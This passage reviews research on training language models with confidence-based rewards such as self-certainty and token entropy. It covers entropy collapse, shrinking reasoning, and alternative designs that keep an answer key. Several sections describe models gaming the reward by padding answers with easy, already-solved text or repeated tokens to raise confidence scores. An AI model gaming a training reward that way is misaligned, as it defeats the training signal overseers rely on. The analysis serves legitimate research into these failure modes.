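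| | Near the start | Verified rewards, step 100 | Confidence rewards, step 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 7,300 | 5,300 | 731 to 1,049 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.21 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 24.5 | 30.6 to 36.2 |
| Density of reasoning words | 12.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017 to 0.030 |

The fall in trajectory entropy is an entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs lose nearly all their variety. Reinforcement learning then provides little training signal, because it depends on differences between the traces in a group, and those traces are nearly identical.

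Shorter traces may also explain the early gains. Traces averaged 7,300 tokens against a limit of 8,192, so many must have been cut off. If the traces that finished averaged 5,000 tokens, for example, about 72% were cut off. A reward that made the model slightly briefer would let it finish more programs, but would do harm once the model started dropping reasoning it needed. The effect of a longer limit is consistent with this explanation. At step 80, doubling the limit raised the verified-reward model's score on AIME 2024 from 25.2% to 28.6%, while the confidence-trained models stopped benefiting from it at later checkpoints.

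A model can also raise its average token confidence, measured as lower entropy, either by removing uncertain tokens or by adding near-certain ones. Suppose a trace has 500 uncertain tokens with an entropy of 1 nat and 500 near-certain ones at 0.1, for an average of 0.55. Deleting the uncertain half lowers the average to 0.1, while keeping all the tokens and adding 4,000 repeated ones with no entropy lowers it to 0.11. Both kinds of failure appeared in the study's further runs. With 8 or 12 traces per problem, the token-entropy reward produced answers of under 1,400 tokens. With 16 traces, the appendix reports answers of about 8,100 tokens by step 160, which is hard to reconcile with the short answers at step 100 unless the model first shortened its answers and then lengthened them to the limit.

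Larger models did not all behave the same way. These are the percentages of sampled programs that passed on LiveCodeBench v5, with the best confidence reward for each model:

| Starting model | Verified rewards | Best confidence reward | Random rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 16,000-token limit | 18.5 | 14.5 (top-two gap) | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 17.1 (top-two gap) | 15.5 |
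| Qwen3-4B, 16,000-token limit | 34.6 | 41.5 (self-certainty) | not run |

For the 1.5B model, random rewards beat all four confidence rewards on this benchmark and on AIME 2024. (The 7B model's random-reward score comes from a test with a longer limit, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest of its row.)

Jin and colleagues attribute the Qwen3-4B result to model capacity, but the 7B model collapsed much like the 1.5B one, so size can't be the whole explanation. Self-certainty's lead also disappeared on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of newer problems, where it scored 26.3% and verified rewards scored 26.5%. Perhaps some of the older problems were in Qwen3's pretraining data, and sharpening helped it produce solutions it had partly memorized. The result still shows that a confidence reward doesn't always ruin a model within one pass.

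### Why the two separation tests could disagree

The experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter:

| | Intuitor test | Code test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-3B, base | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained to reason |
| Training data | 7,500 mathematics problems | 6,753 programming problems |
| Updates in one pass | 58 | 105 |
| Traces per problem | 7 | 16 |
| Penalty for drifting | Yes | No |
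| Length during training | Rose | Fell by more than 85% |
| Answers tested | One per problem, greedy | Eight per problem, sampled |

The most important difference between the two tests is probably their timing. Jin and colleagues ran their separation test at step 105, when the self-certainty model was already in decline, rather than at step 30 or 50, when the confidence-trained models were at their best. The Intuitor model had not collapsed by the time of its test. Training on confidence may at first improve how well it separates right answers from wrong ones and later weaken it, which would make both results correct.

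Length could also explain some of the gap. The verified-reward model still wrote about 5,300 tokens on average, so some of its programs would have hit the limit and failed. If those traces also had lower confidence, as long wrong traces often do, they would make its separation look better. The self-certainty model wrote short answers and had few such traces.

A uniform rise in confidence, which is Jin and colleagues' explanation for the weaker separation, can't have caused it, because the rank-biserial correlation depends only on order. If right programs score 24 and 26 and wrong ones score 23 and 25, adding 10 to all four leaves their order unchanged. For the correlation to fall, confidence must have risen more for some wrong programs than for right ones that used to score higher. That is more worrying than a uniform rise, because the reward was moving in the wrong direction on those pairs.

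Neither test measures the link between confidence and correctness within a question, which GRPO uses. The Intuitor model could therefore have improved at recognising easy problems without improving at choosing between two solutions to the same problem. Measuring the within-question AUC at several checkpoints, on the same model with mathematics and then with code, would show whether this link strengthens, weakens, or does one and then the other during training.

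### Frozen and moving scorers

Zhao and colleagues think a confidence reward keeps tracking correctness if the model that computes it changes along with the model in training. To test this, they trained one model on self-certainty scores from a frozen copy of the starting model and another on its own current scores, as Intuitor normally does.

Training with the frozen scorer failed at around step 100. The model learned to answer the question and then append an already-solved problem. The extra text was easy to predict, so it raised the average self-certainty. For example, if a 300-token solution averages 20 and the model adds 300 tokens that average 26, the score rises to 23 without any change to the answer. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. The run with the moving scorer stayed stable.

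The experiment shows that a confidence score from a fixed model is easy to exploit. It is much weaker evidence that a score from a model that keeps being updated is safe. The arithmetic of padding is the same in both cases, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain why updating the model should remove the incentive to pad.

The team's work on larger models suggests that a moving scorer, one updated during training, doesn't prevent a model from going on to an unrelated problem after it answers. With a moving scorer and the original training recipe, Qwen2.5-7B did this more as training progressed. The team stabilised training by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more traces per problem. The 3B model's prompt had told it to stop as soon as it gave its answer, which may also have held this behaviour back. Every confidence reward in the code study also used a moving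 scorer.

The choice of confidence measure affected stability in the Intuitor experiments. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself, rewarding low entropy soon made the model print one character repeatedly, whatever the prompt. On the 3B model, the entropy reward peaked at about the same level as self-certainty and then declined over two passes, while self-certainty held steady. When the team adjusted the weights to raise self-certainty directly, without reinforcement learning, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

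Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give a derivation that helps explain that collapse. (They are not the group that rewarded low semantic entropy.) If z(v) is the raw score of token v and N is the size of the vocabulary, then

∂ KL(U ‖ p) / ∂z(v) = p(v) − 1/N

Raising self-certainty directly raises the score of every token whose probability is above 1/N, where N is the vocabulary size (1/N is 0.00001 for 100,000 tokens), and lowers the rest. It pushes hardest on the most likely token, whether or not that token is right. Intuitor applies this pressure less directly, through GRPO's scoring within groups, but Zhang and colleagues prove that all three confidence rewards they study lower entropy in a simplified model with a separate score for every context and token.

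### Sharpening toward right and wrong answers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, ask where such training ends up. Their main theorem and most of their experiments reward agreement with the most common answer among a model's samples, a different signal with a similar risk. If p is the probability of the most common answer, then training to the optimum on a fixed reward changes it to

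p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the drift penalty. In the pen problem, if the model answers 26 with a probability of 0.6 and β is 1, the probability rises to 0.80 after one such step, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three. In the limit, every trace that ends in another answer disappears.

The theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that each update makes it more common. Real training takes only part of each step, so it will approach the limit more slowly than these numbers suggest. He et al. extend the argument to confidence rewards and conclude that all such rewards sharpen the model's starting distribution.

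Rewarding the probability of a trace can move a model away from the answer a vote would choose if that answer's probability is spread over many traces. Suppose the model reaches 26 through ten differently worded solutions, each with a probability of 0.06, and 36 through one stock solution with a probability of 0.4. A vote favours 26 by 60 to 40. But if the reward is the log-probability of the trace under the starting model and β is 1, training squares each trace's probability and rescales, so the probability of 26 falls to about 0.18, even if 26 is correct.

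He and colleagues followed this process on individual questions, and their study is the most direct evidence on the within-question link during training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 epochs, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, the greedy-decoded answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. The outcome depended on whether the most confident of the eight traces sampled at each step was usually right. On the problem that went from right to wrong, the most confident trace kept switching between right and wrong.

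In a further experiment, the team trained the model on six problems for which its most confident trace was usually wrong, and it became able to solve two problems outside that set. This fits the earlier finding, because both problems had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. Confidence already favoured their right answers, so any general push toward confident traces would help the model solve them.

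The model also improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 after training on 32 problems whose most common answer was almost always wrong. It could not have learned the right answers to those problems from the reward, so it must have learned something more general, such as tidier formatting or less rambling. Higher benchmark scores therefore don't show that the model's confident answers to the training problems were correct.

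The gains disappeared with more data and more training steps. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with an agreement reward, it initially performed as well as it did with verified rewards, then got worse even as the agreement reward kept rising. He et al. tuned four settings across five rewards, and performance eventually declined with nearly every combination. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

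The choice of reward affected how the model failed. Self-certainty and agreement degraded most slowly. Rewarding the raw probability of a trace made answers very short, and the two entropy rewards led to repetition. But self-certainty declined furthest in the code study's main runs, so its stability in mathematics doesn't carry over to every model and subject.

### The starting model

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, appears in both He and colleagues' work and the code study. On mathematics with the agreement reward, its reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 throughout training, while that of the base Qwen2.5-1.5B fell nearly to zero by step 200. On code with confidence rewards, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B collapsed. Its starting weights alone can't explain the collapse, but the studies differed in both subject and reward, so either could be responsible.

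The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved before it declined. He et al. propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from verified rewards. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more. Their definition of collapse compares the agreement reward with the true reward, so the method requires an answer key, although they say it doesn't.

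Zhang and colleagues tested how the starting model matters by training several with self-certainty on MATH. They report MATH500 accuracy, in percent, as training progressed:

| Starting model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
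| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

Only the model specialised in mathematics kept improving. Zhang and colleagues think its knowledge of the subject lets it reason well even as its entropy falls, which fits the sharpening account.

The first row is hard to reconcile with Intuitor. Zhao and colleagues trained the same 3B base model on the same 7,500 problems with the same reward, and it reached 61.2% after one pass of 58 steps, while Zhang and colleagues' model was at 49.6% by step 60. Both groups used 128 problems per update, and one sampled seven traces per problem while the other sampled eight.

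The learning rate is a plausible cause of the conflicting results. The learning rate and drift penalty in Zhao and colleagues' main text each differ by a factor of ten from those in their table of settings, so another team could easily have used different values. They also report that Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse at one learning rate, but trained stably at a third of that rate. This conflict is more informative than the one with the code study because the result reversed even though the model, subject and reward were the same.

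Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to their entropy at the start of training. To test this, they blended the weights of the base and instruction-tuned 3B models. Blends with at most 15% instruction-tuned weights started with an entropy of 0.49 or more and improved. At 20%, the starting entropy was 0.44 and there was little or no gain. But the blends also differ in how well they follow instructions, and a model that already formats its answers has less to gain from learning to do so.

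He et al. raise a stronger objection: high entropy can't be what makes a model suitable, because base models start with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions, yet they collapsed sooner and had less accurate rewards. The instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models that improved with Intuitor are also evidence against a simple rule that instruction-tuned models gain nothing.

The early rise in the table is mostly formatting, at least for the 3B base model. Zhang and colleagues sorted its MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format. Before training, 291 answers were right, but only 260 of those were also in the right format. By step 20, 289 were right and 288 of them were properly formatted. The score had gone up although the number of right answers had not. By step 40, the number of right answers had dropped to 261. (The paper gives a total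 of 235, but that is the number of wrong answers.)

The length limit distorts the results for Qwen3. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens on MATH500, which is short for models that reason at length, and 20,480 on AIME 2025. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 79.8% on MATH500 by step 60. On AIME 2025, it rose from 50.0% to 61.5% by step 20, then fell to 30.8% by step 80. Shorter reasoning helps when the limit would otherwise cut the model off, but it can lower accuracy on harder problems with a higher limit.

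### The words that vanish

Zhang and colleagues also counted 14 words that tend to have high entropy and mark a turn in the reasoning: "but", "however", "wait", "suppose", "assume", "if", "let", "check", "unless", "perhaps", "maybe", "might", "alternatively" and "recall". Over 80 steps of training on self-certainty, the frequency of these words on MATH500 fell from 0.054 to 0.034 for Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.053 to 0.044 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.007 to 0.003 for Qwen2.5-3B.

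In one example, training Qwen3-1.7B with the token-entropy reward first helped and then hurt. The model had to find the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by x² − 1. Before training, it found the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept questioning whether the answer should be in a different form until it ran out of tokens. After 40 steps, it solved the problem cleanly. After 80 steps, it worked quickly, added up the x terms wrongly and gave −5x + 3 without checking. Before training, the model had checked its answer by substituting x = 1, which would have exposed this mistake.

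The evidence that losing these words causes the decline is weaker than the example suggests. The 3B model lost nearly half of them in the first 20 steps, while its score was rising. For Qwen3-4B, their frequency settled at about 0.044 from step 20 on, but MATH500 accuracy kept falling until step 60. Some of the lost words were probably part of pointless rechecking and others part of useful corrections, and the word counts don't separate the two. They also don't show whether the model stopped checking its work or only stopped writing that it was doing so.

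### Stopping early, restraint and switching rewards

Supporters of confidence rewards have several answers to these failures, the simplest being to stop training before the decline. Some models do improve early on, and Zhao and colleagues point out that Intuitor learns faster at first than training with verified rewards. After ten steps, the 3B model scored 61.8% on MATH500 with self-certainty rewards and 59.6% with verified rewards.

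It is hard to know when to stop training without labelled answers. Accuracy peaked at about step 20 for Zhang and colleagues' 3B model and between steps 30 and 50 in the main code runs, and the confidence reward kept rising after the peak. A small labelled test set would solve the problem, though the method would then depend on some labels. A sudden fall in length or entropy might be a usable warning, since measuring either requires no labels, but none of these studies tests a stopping rule based on them.

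Another way to counter the collapse is to add a drift penalty. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against degeneration, although it made little difference to their mathematics scores. In the code study, a penalty of 0.005 slowed the collapse without preventing it. The log-probability run finished at 14.2% with the penalty and 13.9% without it, and the top-two-gap run at 14.1% and 13.3%. The token-entropy run did worse with the penalty, finishing at 12.7% rather than 13.9%. The runs ended at different steps, so these comparisons are rough.

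Jin and colleagues recommend a moderate number of traces and a high sampling temperature, but in their own experiments, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered final accuracy for all four confidence rewards. Their advice on the number of traces is also uncertain, because the runs with 8 or 12 traces stopped much earlier than the 16-trace run they outperformed. On mathematics, Zhao and colleagues found that increasing the number of traces from 7 to 14 raised MATH500 accuracy from 61.2% to 64.4%.

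Training on a small set of problems seems to protect better against collapse. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training did not collapse with 128 or fewer problems, but it did with 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, and the model trained on 32 problems drifted about half as far from its starting distribution as the one trained on 512. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 was also stable, which may be why methods that adapt to a test set, as RENT mostly did, report good results. All these runs used the agreement reward. When Jin and colleagues applied confidence rewards directly to the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5, performance still declined, though later, and the score with self-certainty as the reward fell from 16% to 10%.

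The most practical reply is to use confidence as a warm-up before verified rewards. In the Intuitor experiments, this beat two passes of verified rewards on MATH500, but on GSM8K the gap was only 83.8% to 83.4%. Jin and colleagues tried the same idea on code, taking checkpoints from confidence training and continuing with verified rewards for 40 steps:

| Reward used for warm-up | Accuracy from step 50 (%) | Accuracy from step 105 (%) |
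| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-certainty | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Top-two gap | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| Log-probability | 14.3 | 13.9, then 12.9 |

Training from scratch with verified rewards reached 15.4%. Only the self-certainty model clearly supports Jin and colleagues' conclusion that late checkpoints can't recover. The log-probability model recovered briefly and then declined, and the other two came within half a point of their step-50 counterparts. The token-entropy model was still improving when the run ended, even though its entropy started at about 0.13, so a collapsed model can sometimes recover if an answer key becomes available.

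The code results show that a short warm-up did little harm, but they don't show that it helped. A warm-up could still save money if 50 steps without test cases replaced steps that needed them. Establishing that would require comparing the warmed-up models with one that had only 40 steps of verified rewards and no warm-up. Jin and colleagues report no such comparison.

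## Whether to reward low entropy at every token

Confidence rewards such as RENT's use the average entropy over all tokens, so high entropy at any token lowers a trace's reward. This works as intended if high entropy usually means that the reasoning has gone wrong, but it penalises exploration if high entropy usually marks a choice between several good ways to continue.

### Two uncertain tokens in a hundred

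Suppose a model writes four traces of 100 tokens each for the same question. Traces A, C and D each have the same entropy at every token. Trace B has an entropy of 0.05 nats at 98 tokens and 1.5 at the other two, so its mean is (98 × 0.05 + 2 × 1.5) / 100 = 0.079. The reward is the mean entropy with its sign flipped, and its standard deviation across the group is about 0.011. GRPO gives the traces these scores:

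| Trace | Answer | Mean entropy | Score with low entropy as the reward | Score with verified rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Wrong | 0.050 | +1.36 | −1 |
| B, with two forks | Right | 0.079 | −1.31 | +1 |
| C | Right | 0.060 | +0.44 | +1 |
| D | Wrong | 0.070 | −0.48 | −1 |

A and B rank differently only because of the two forks. The gap between A and B is just 0.029 nats, but dividing by the standard deviation produces a full-size update, larger than the one from grading with the answer key.

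The update also falls mainly on the forks, because the gradient on a drawn token is proportional to one minus its probability. An entropy of 1.5 corresponds to four or five equally likely options, so the token drawn at each fork had a probability of about 0.22, which makes this factor 0.78. Elsewhere in B the factor is about 0.01. Training therefore mostly makes the model less likely to repeat the two choices it made on its way to the right answer.

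These numbers are invented, and the opposite case is just as easy to build. If A had the forks instead of B, the right trace would get +1.36 and the wrong one −1.31. Evidence from real traces doesn't strongly favour either case. In Zhou and colleagues' reasoning models, the right trace was the more uncertain of the two nearly half the time.

### Verified rewards lower entropy too

Supporters of confidence rewards can fairly reply that training with an answer key also makes models more certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, using verified rewards. Entropy fell towards zero in every run while accuracy rose. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

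The two curves moved together so closely that the team could fit them with one equation, in which R is accuracy, H is mean token entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

For the Qwen2.5 models, the equation, fitted to the first 36 steps, predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Falling entropy is therefore not a fault in itself. But the team warn that the pattern may not be universal, since other groups have seen different entropy curves with other starting models or training data.

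Their theory shows where the two kinds of reward differ. For a small update in a simplified model, with a training method called natural policy gradient, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p, A)

Here η is the learning rate, p is the probability of an output and A is its score. Entropy falls when likely outputs score well and rises when unlikely ones do. Suppose a model is split 60–40 between two tokens. If an update based on the answer key raises the likelier token to 70%, entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.61. If it instead raises the other token to 50%, entropy rises to 0.69.

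A confidence reward can't produce the second outcome in this simplified model. If the reward is the log-probability, scaled as in GRPO, the covariance equals the standard deviation of the log-probabilities. That is positive whenever some outputs are likelier than others, so entropy falls whichever token is right. Falling entropy is therefore no longer a sign that the model's likelier outputs were right, as it is with an answer key.

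Cui and colleagues also measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole trace as one output and comparing traces for the same question. It stayed positive throughout, which is some of the best evidence that, within a question, more probable traces tend to be right, even during training. It was lower on harder questions, where a model most needs help. It also shrank as training went on, but this doesn't show that the separation between right and wrong traces weakened, because covariance also shrinks when traces become more alike. The covariance weights each score by the trace's probability, so it can't be converted into an AUC.

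Losing entropy still seems to do harm when the reward is verified. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were worse calibrated. Cui and colleagues think the loss limits accuracy, since their equation gives an accuracy of b − a once entropy reaches zero. They propose two ways to slow the loss, both of which target tokens with high covariance, meaning likely tokens that the reward makes even more likely. Clip-Cov skips the update on a random share of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance.

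verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation of an open-source training library, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did. It raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32B model. About two thirds of the 32B gain came from two AIME sets of 30 problems each. But KL-Cov beat GRPO on every benchmark at both sizes, so a model can gain accuracy without losing as much entropy.

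Some of the entropy loss may come from GRPO's clipping rather than from the reward. GRPO limits how far a token's probability can rise or fall in one update. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit lowers it. Their theoretical analysis uses random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right.

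### Designs that use confidence more selectively

Several groups have used confidence in more limited ways than averaging it over all tokens and rewarding the result. Most of their methods need an answer key:

| Design | What the model's probabilities decide | Needs an answer key? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low entropy at every token | The ranking of all traces | No |
| Probability of the final answer | The ranking of all traces | Yes, if the reference answer is the one scored |
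| Separate treatment of thinking and answering | The ranking of right traces | Yes |
| Limit on cumulative entropy | The ranking of right traces | Yes |
| Semantic and token entropy with verified rewards | The order of questions and the size of updates | Yes, but not for ordering the questions |
| Different limits for high- and low-entropy tokens | The size of updates | Yes |

### Scoring only the final answer

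Scoring only the final answer means that forks in the reasoning cost nothing. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, let the model write its reasoning c, then reward the log-probability it gives to the reference answer a*:

reward = log p(a* | q, c)

In the pen problem, if the reasoning ends in 36, the probability of 26 might be 0.001, for a reward of −6.9. If the reasoning ends in 26, that probability might be 0.99, for a reward of −0.01. The method needs a reference answer but no program to check answers, so it can also be used to train on questions with long written answers.

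The team tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. On two mathematics datasets, rewards based on the reference answer's probability did slightly better than ordinary verified rewards under greedy decoding. On long answers, such as proofs, the log-probability reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, and it did so because the models nearly stopped writing out their reasoning.

Without a reference answer, the model would have to score its own answer, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found such scores to be a poor guide to accuracy. Scoring only the final answer therefore seems a good design only when an answer key is available.

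Kwiatkowski and colleagues also say that rewards computed without any reference generally can't beat rewards based on correctness, unless the starting model already covers the right solutions well. They are summarising other groups' work here, not reporting their own experiments.

### Penalising entropy only in right traces

Two methods reward low entropy but apply the reward only to traces with right answers. Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, noticed that reasoning models with higher average entropy write longer responses, and that entropy is higher in the thinking phase than in the answer the model writes up afterwards. Their penalty is

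P = max(0, H_think − α · H_answer)

H_think and H_answer are the mean token entropies of the thinking and answer phases. A correct trace gets a base score of up to 1, minus the penalty P, and an incorrect one gets a fixed low score. With α = 1, the main setting, entropy in the answer phase offsets the penalty for entropy in the thinking phase. If the thinking averages 0.30 nats and the answer 0.10, P is 0.20.

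The answer key makes this much safer than a pure entropy reward. Suppose all tokens in the same four traces count as thinking, and right traces get a base score of 1 and wrong ones 0. The rewards are then 0 for A and D, 0.921 for B and 0.940 for C. After GRPO's scaling, B gets +0.98 instead of −1.31, and its two forks lower its reward by only 0.04 relative to C.

If every trace in a group is right, however, entropy alone decides the ranking, and the scaling magnifies small differences again. This probably happened often, because Huang and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a benchmark on which their 4B and 8B models already scored about 95%. Pushing hard on low entropy does less harm there, since it can't reinforce a wrong answer. These are their results averaged over GSM8K, MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023:

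| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, PEAR (%) | Tokens before | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, PEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.4 | 66.4 | 64.6 | 4,853 | 4,341 | 3,016 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 8,614 | 7,596 | 3,498 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | 84.4 | 83.1 | 7,751 | 7,113 | 3,476 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that PEAR shortened responses by 38% to 59% and lost less than a point of accuracy. However, its accuracy was 1.3 to 2.6 points lower than that of GRPO, which used the same answer key. One AIME problem moves these averages by 0.8 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but PEAR scored lower than GRPO on all three models. PEAR saves a lot of computation, but there is no sign that the entropy penalty improved the reasoning.

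The team also varied α on Qwen3-4B. Ignoring the answer phase (α = 0) lowered accuracy, and penalising entropy in both phases (α = −1) lowered it further. They attribute this to the model lowering entropy indiscriminately to collect reward. The result counts against rewarding low entropy everywhere, even with an answer key. But it suggests that the harm came from the answer phase, where the model is usually most certain, whereas under the forking-token view it would come from the thinking phase.

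Another of their experiments suggests that removing many of the uncertain tokens from a finished trace need not hurt accuracy. They deleted the 20% or 40% of thinking tokens with the highest entropy and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy held steady or improved, and dropped sharply only when they deleted 60% or more. But as in other tests on shortened traces, the deleted tokens may already have influenced the reasoning that remained.

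In *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, Bin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) want models to explore at the start of a trace and then commit to an answer. They track the average entropy of all tokens the model has written so far. On GSM8K, this average rose early and then fell or levelled off in models that answer briefly. In Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode on, it kept rising, even though the right answer often appeared about a third of the way through the trace.

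Their reward uses only the last value of this running average, h, which is simply the trace's mean entropy:

reward = exp(−h) + 1

It applies only to correct traces, which it ranks in the same order as RENT's reward would. It can't distinguish early exploration from late. A trace with an entropy of 0.20 in its first half and 0.05 in its second averages 0.125, as does one with the halves swapped, but only the first follows the pattern the team wants.

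The method shortened responses by 71% on GSM8K and 39% on MATH500 for Qwen3-4B, and by 55% and 33% for Qwen3-8B. Bin and colleagues describe the change in accuracy as small. The reductions were larger on GSM8K, the easier benchmark, where a model has more unnecessary text to cut.

### Changing how strongly each token learns

The remaining designs do not change the verified reward. They use entropy to choose which parts of a trace the model learns from, as the 80/20 experiments did by updating only on the most uncertain fifth of tokens. They mostly try to preserve uncertainty.

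Before training, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, estimate the semantic entropy of the model's responses to each question. They then train the model on the questions in order from low to high semantic entropy. During training, they penalize drift at low-entropy tokens, and more strongly at those with high covariance in Cui and colleagues' sense.

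The ordering needs no answer key, but it ranks a question as easy when the model's answers agree, even if they are wrong. If a model always gives the wrong answer 36 to the pen problem, the semantic entropy is zero and the question comes early. This is harmless with verified rewards, but a confidence reward would reinforce the mistake.

Cao and colleagues report that their method beat other entropy-based methods across six benchmarks, using base models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. When they added a term to GRPO that directly rewards high entropy, entropy grew out of control and training became unstable. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy bonus to each token's score. The bonus is meant to encourage longer and deeper reasoning, and the cap keeps it from overriding the direction that the verified reward sets.

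Archer, the method in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, updates every token but lets uncertain ones change more. In one update, a token among the 20% most uncertain keeps receiving a learning signal until its probability has changed by 50%. For other tokens, the limit is a 20% change, and there is also a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Archer sets the 20% threshold separately for each trace, while the 80/20 method sets it for a whole batch. If the four traces formed a batch, a batch-wide threshold would select 80 of their 400 tokens. These would be B's two forks and 78 tokens from D that are no more uncertain than the rest of D, with none from A or C. A threshold per trace would select 20 tokens from each.

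These are average accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before | GRPO | Top 20% of tokens only | Archer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 67.9 |

The third column supports the 80/20 rule with results from a different team. But a version of Archer that ignored low-entropy tokens scored 66.0 on the 4B model, 1.1 points below full Archer. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that training on near-certain tokens helps somewhat when the reward is verified.

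In the programming runs, removing the drift penalty on low-entropy tokens made entropy fall quickly and repetition rise. The score on LiveCodeBench v5 was 26.6% without the penalty, 29.4% with it, and 26.2% with a penalty five times larger. The starting model was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which collapsed with confidence rewards in Jin and colleagues' code study. Repetition and falling entropy can therefore occur without confidence rewards, though an answer key seems to limit the damage.

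### Training with and without the forks

None of these methods tests whether rewarding low entropy at every token can replace an answer key, because the successful ones all keep the key. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same confidence reward, averaged over every token in one run and over all but the forking tokens in the other. Researchers would measure separation at regular intervals in both runs.

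In the four-trace example, leaving out B's forks changes the scores to +0.90 each for A and B, −0.30 for C and −1.51 for D. The combined score of the two correct traces, B and C, rises from −0.87 to +0.60. Trace A is wrong but still gets a positive score, so the change can remove an unfair penalty but can't make confident traces correct.

Of the runs described above, the closest to the proposed test is PEAR's with α = −1, which penalised entropy in both phases. However, it used an answer key and separated phases rather than tokens, and Huang and colleagues report its effect on accuracy and length but not on separation. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared confidence over different parts of a response, but only before training.

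The result may depend on the definition of a fork. Wang, Yu and colleagues take the top 20% of tokens by entropy, which is about 200 in a trace of 1,000. *ARES* takes the top 5% and also requires the token to be on its list of reasoning words, which leaves at most about 50. Testing both definitions would show whether any benefit comes from exempting words like "however" or from exempting the most uncertain tokens, whatever they are.

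Leaving tokens out of the reward also gives the model a new way to exploit it. With a fixed threshold of 0.672 nats, a token with an entropy of 0.60 lowers the reward but one with 0.70 does not, so training could push the entropy of uncertain tokens above the threshold. If 20% of the tokens in each trace are exempt instead, adding 400 repeated tokens would exempt another 80. One way to reduce the problem is to use a frozen copy of the starting model to identify the forks and the current model to compute the entropy of the other tokens.

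The experiment should also vary the reward and the update separately, since the 80/20 filter changes only the update. Four runs would cover the combinations of including or excluding forks in the reward and including or excluding near-certain tokens in the update. A run with verified rewards and another that rewards only the right format would show how much of any gain comes from better reasoning. Each run would need several random seeds, since Gao and colleagues' scores varied widely between seeds.

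The main measurement would be the within-question AUC on held-out problems, taken about every ten steps, with and without the forks. If the third view is right, leaving out the forks should raise the AUC or at least slow its decline, and the model should keep its corrections for longer. If wrong traces are uncertain at more forks than right traces are, leaving out the forks should bring the AUC closer to 0.5, and the run should do little better than one with random rewards.

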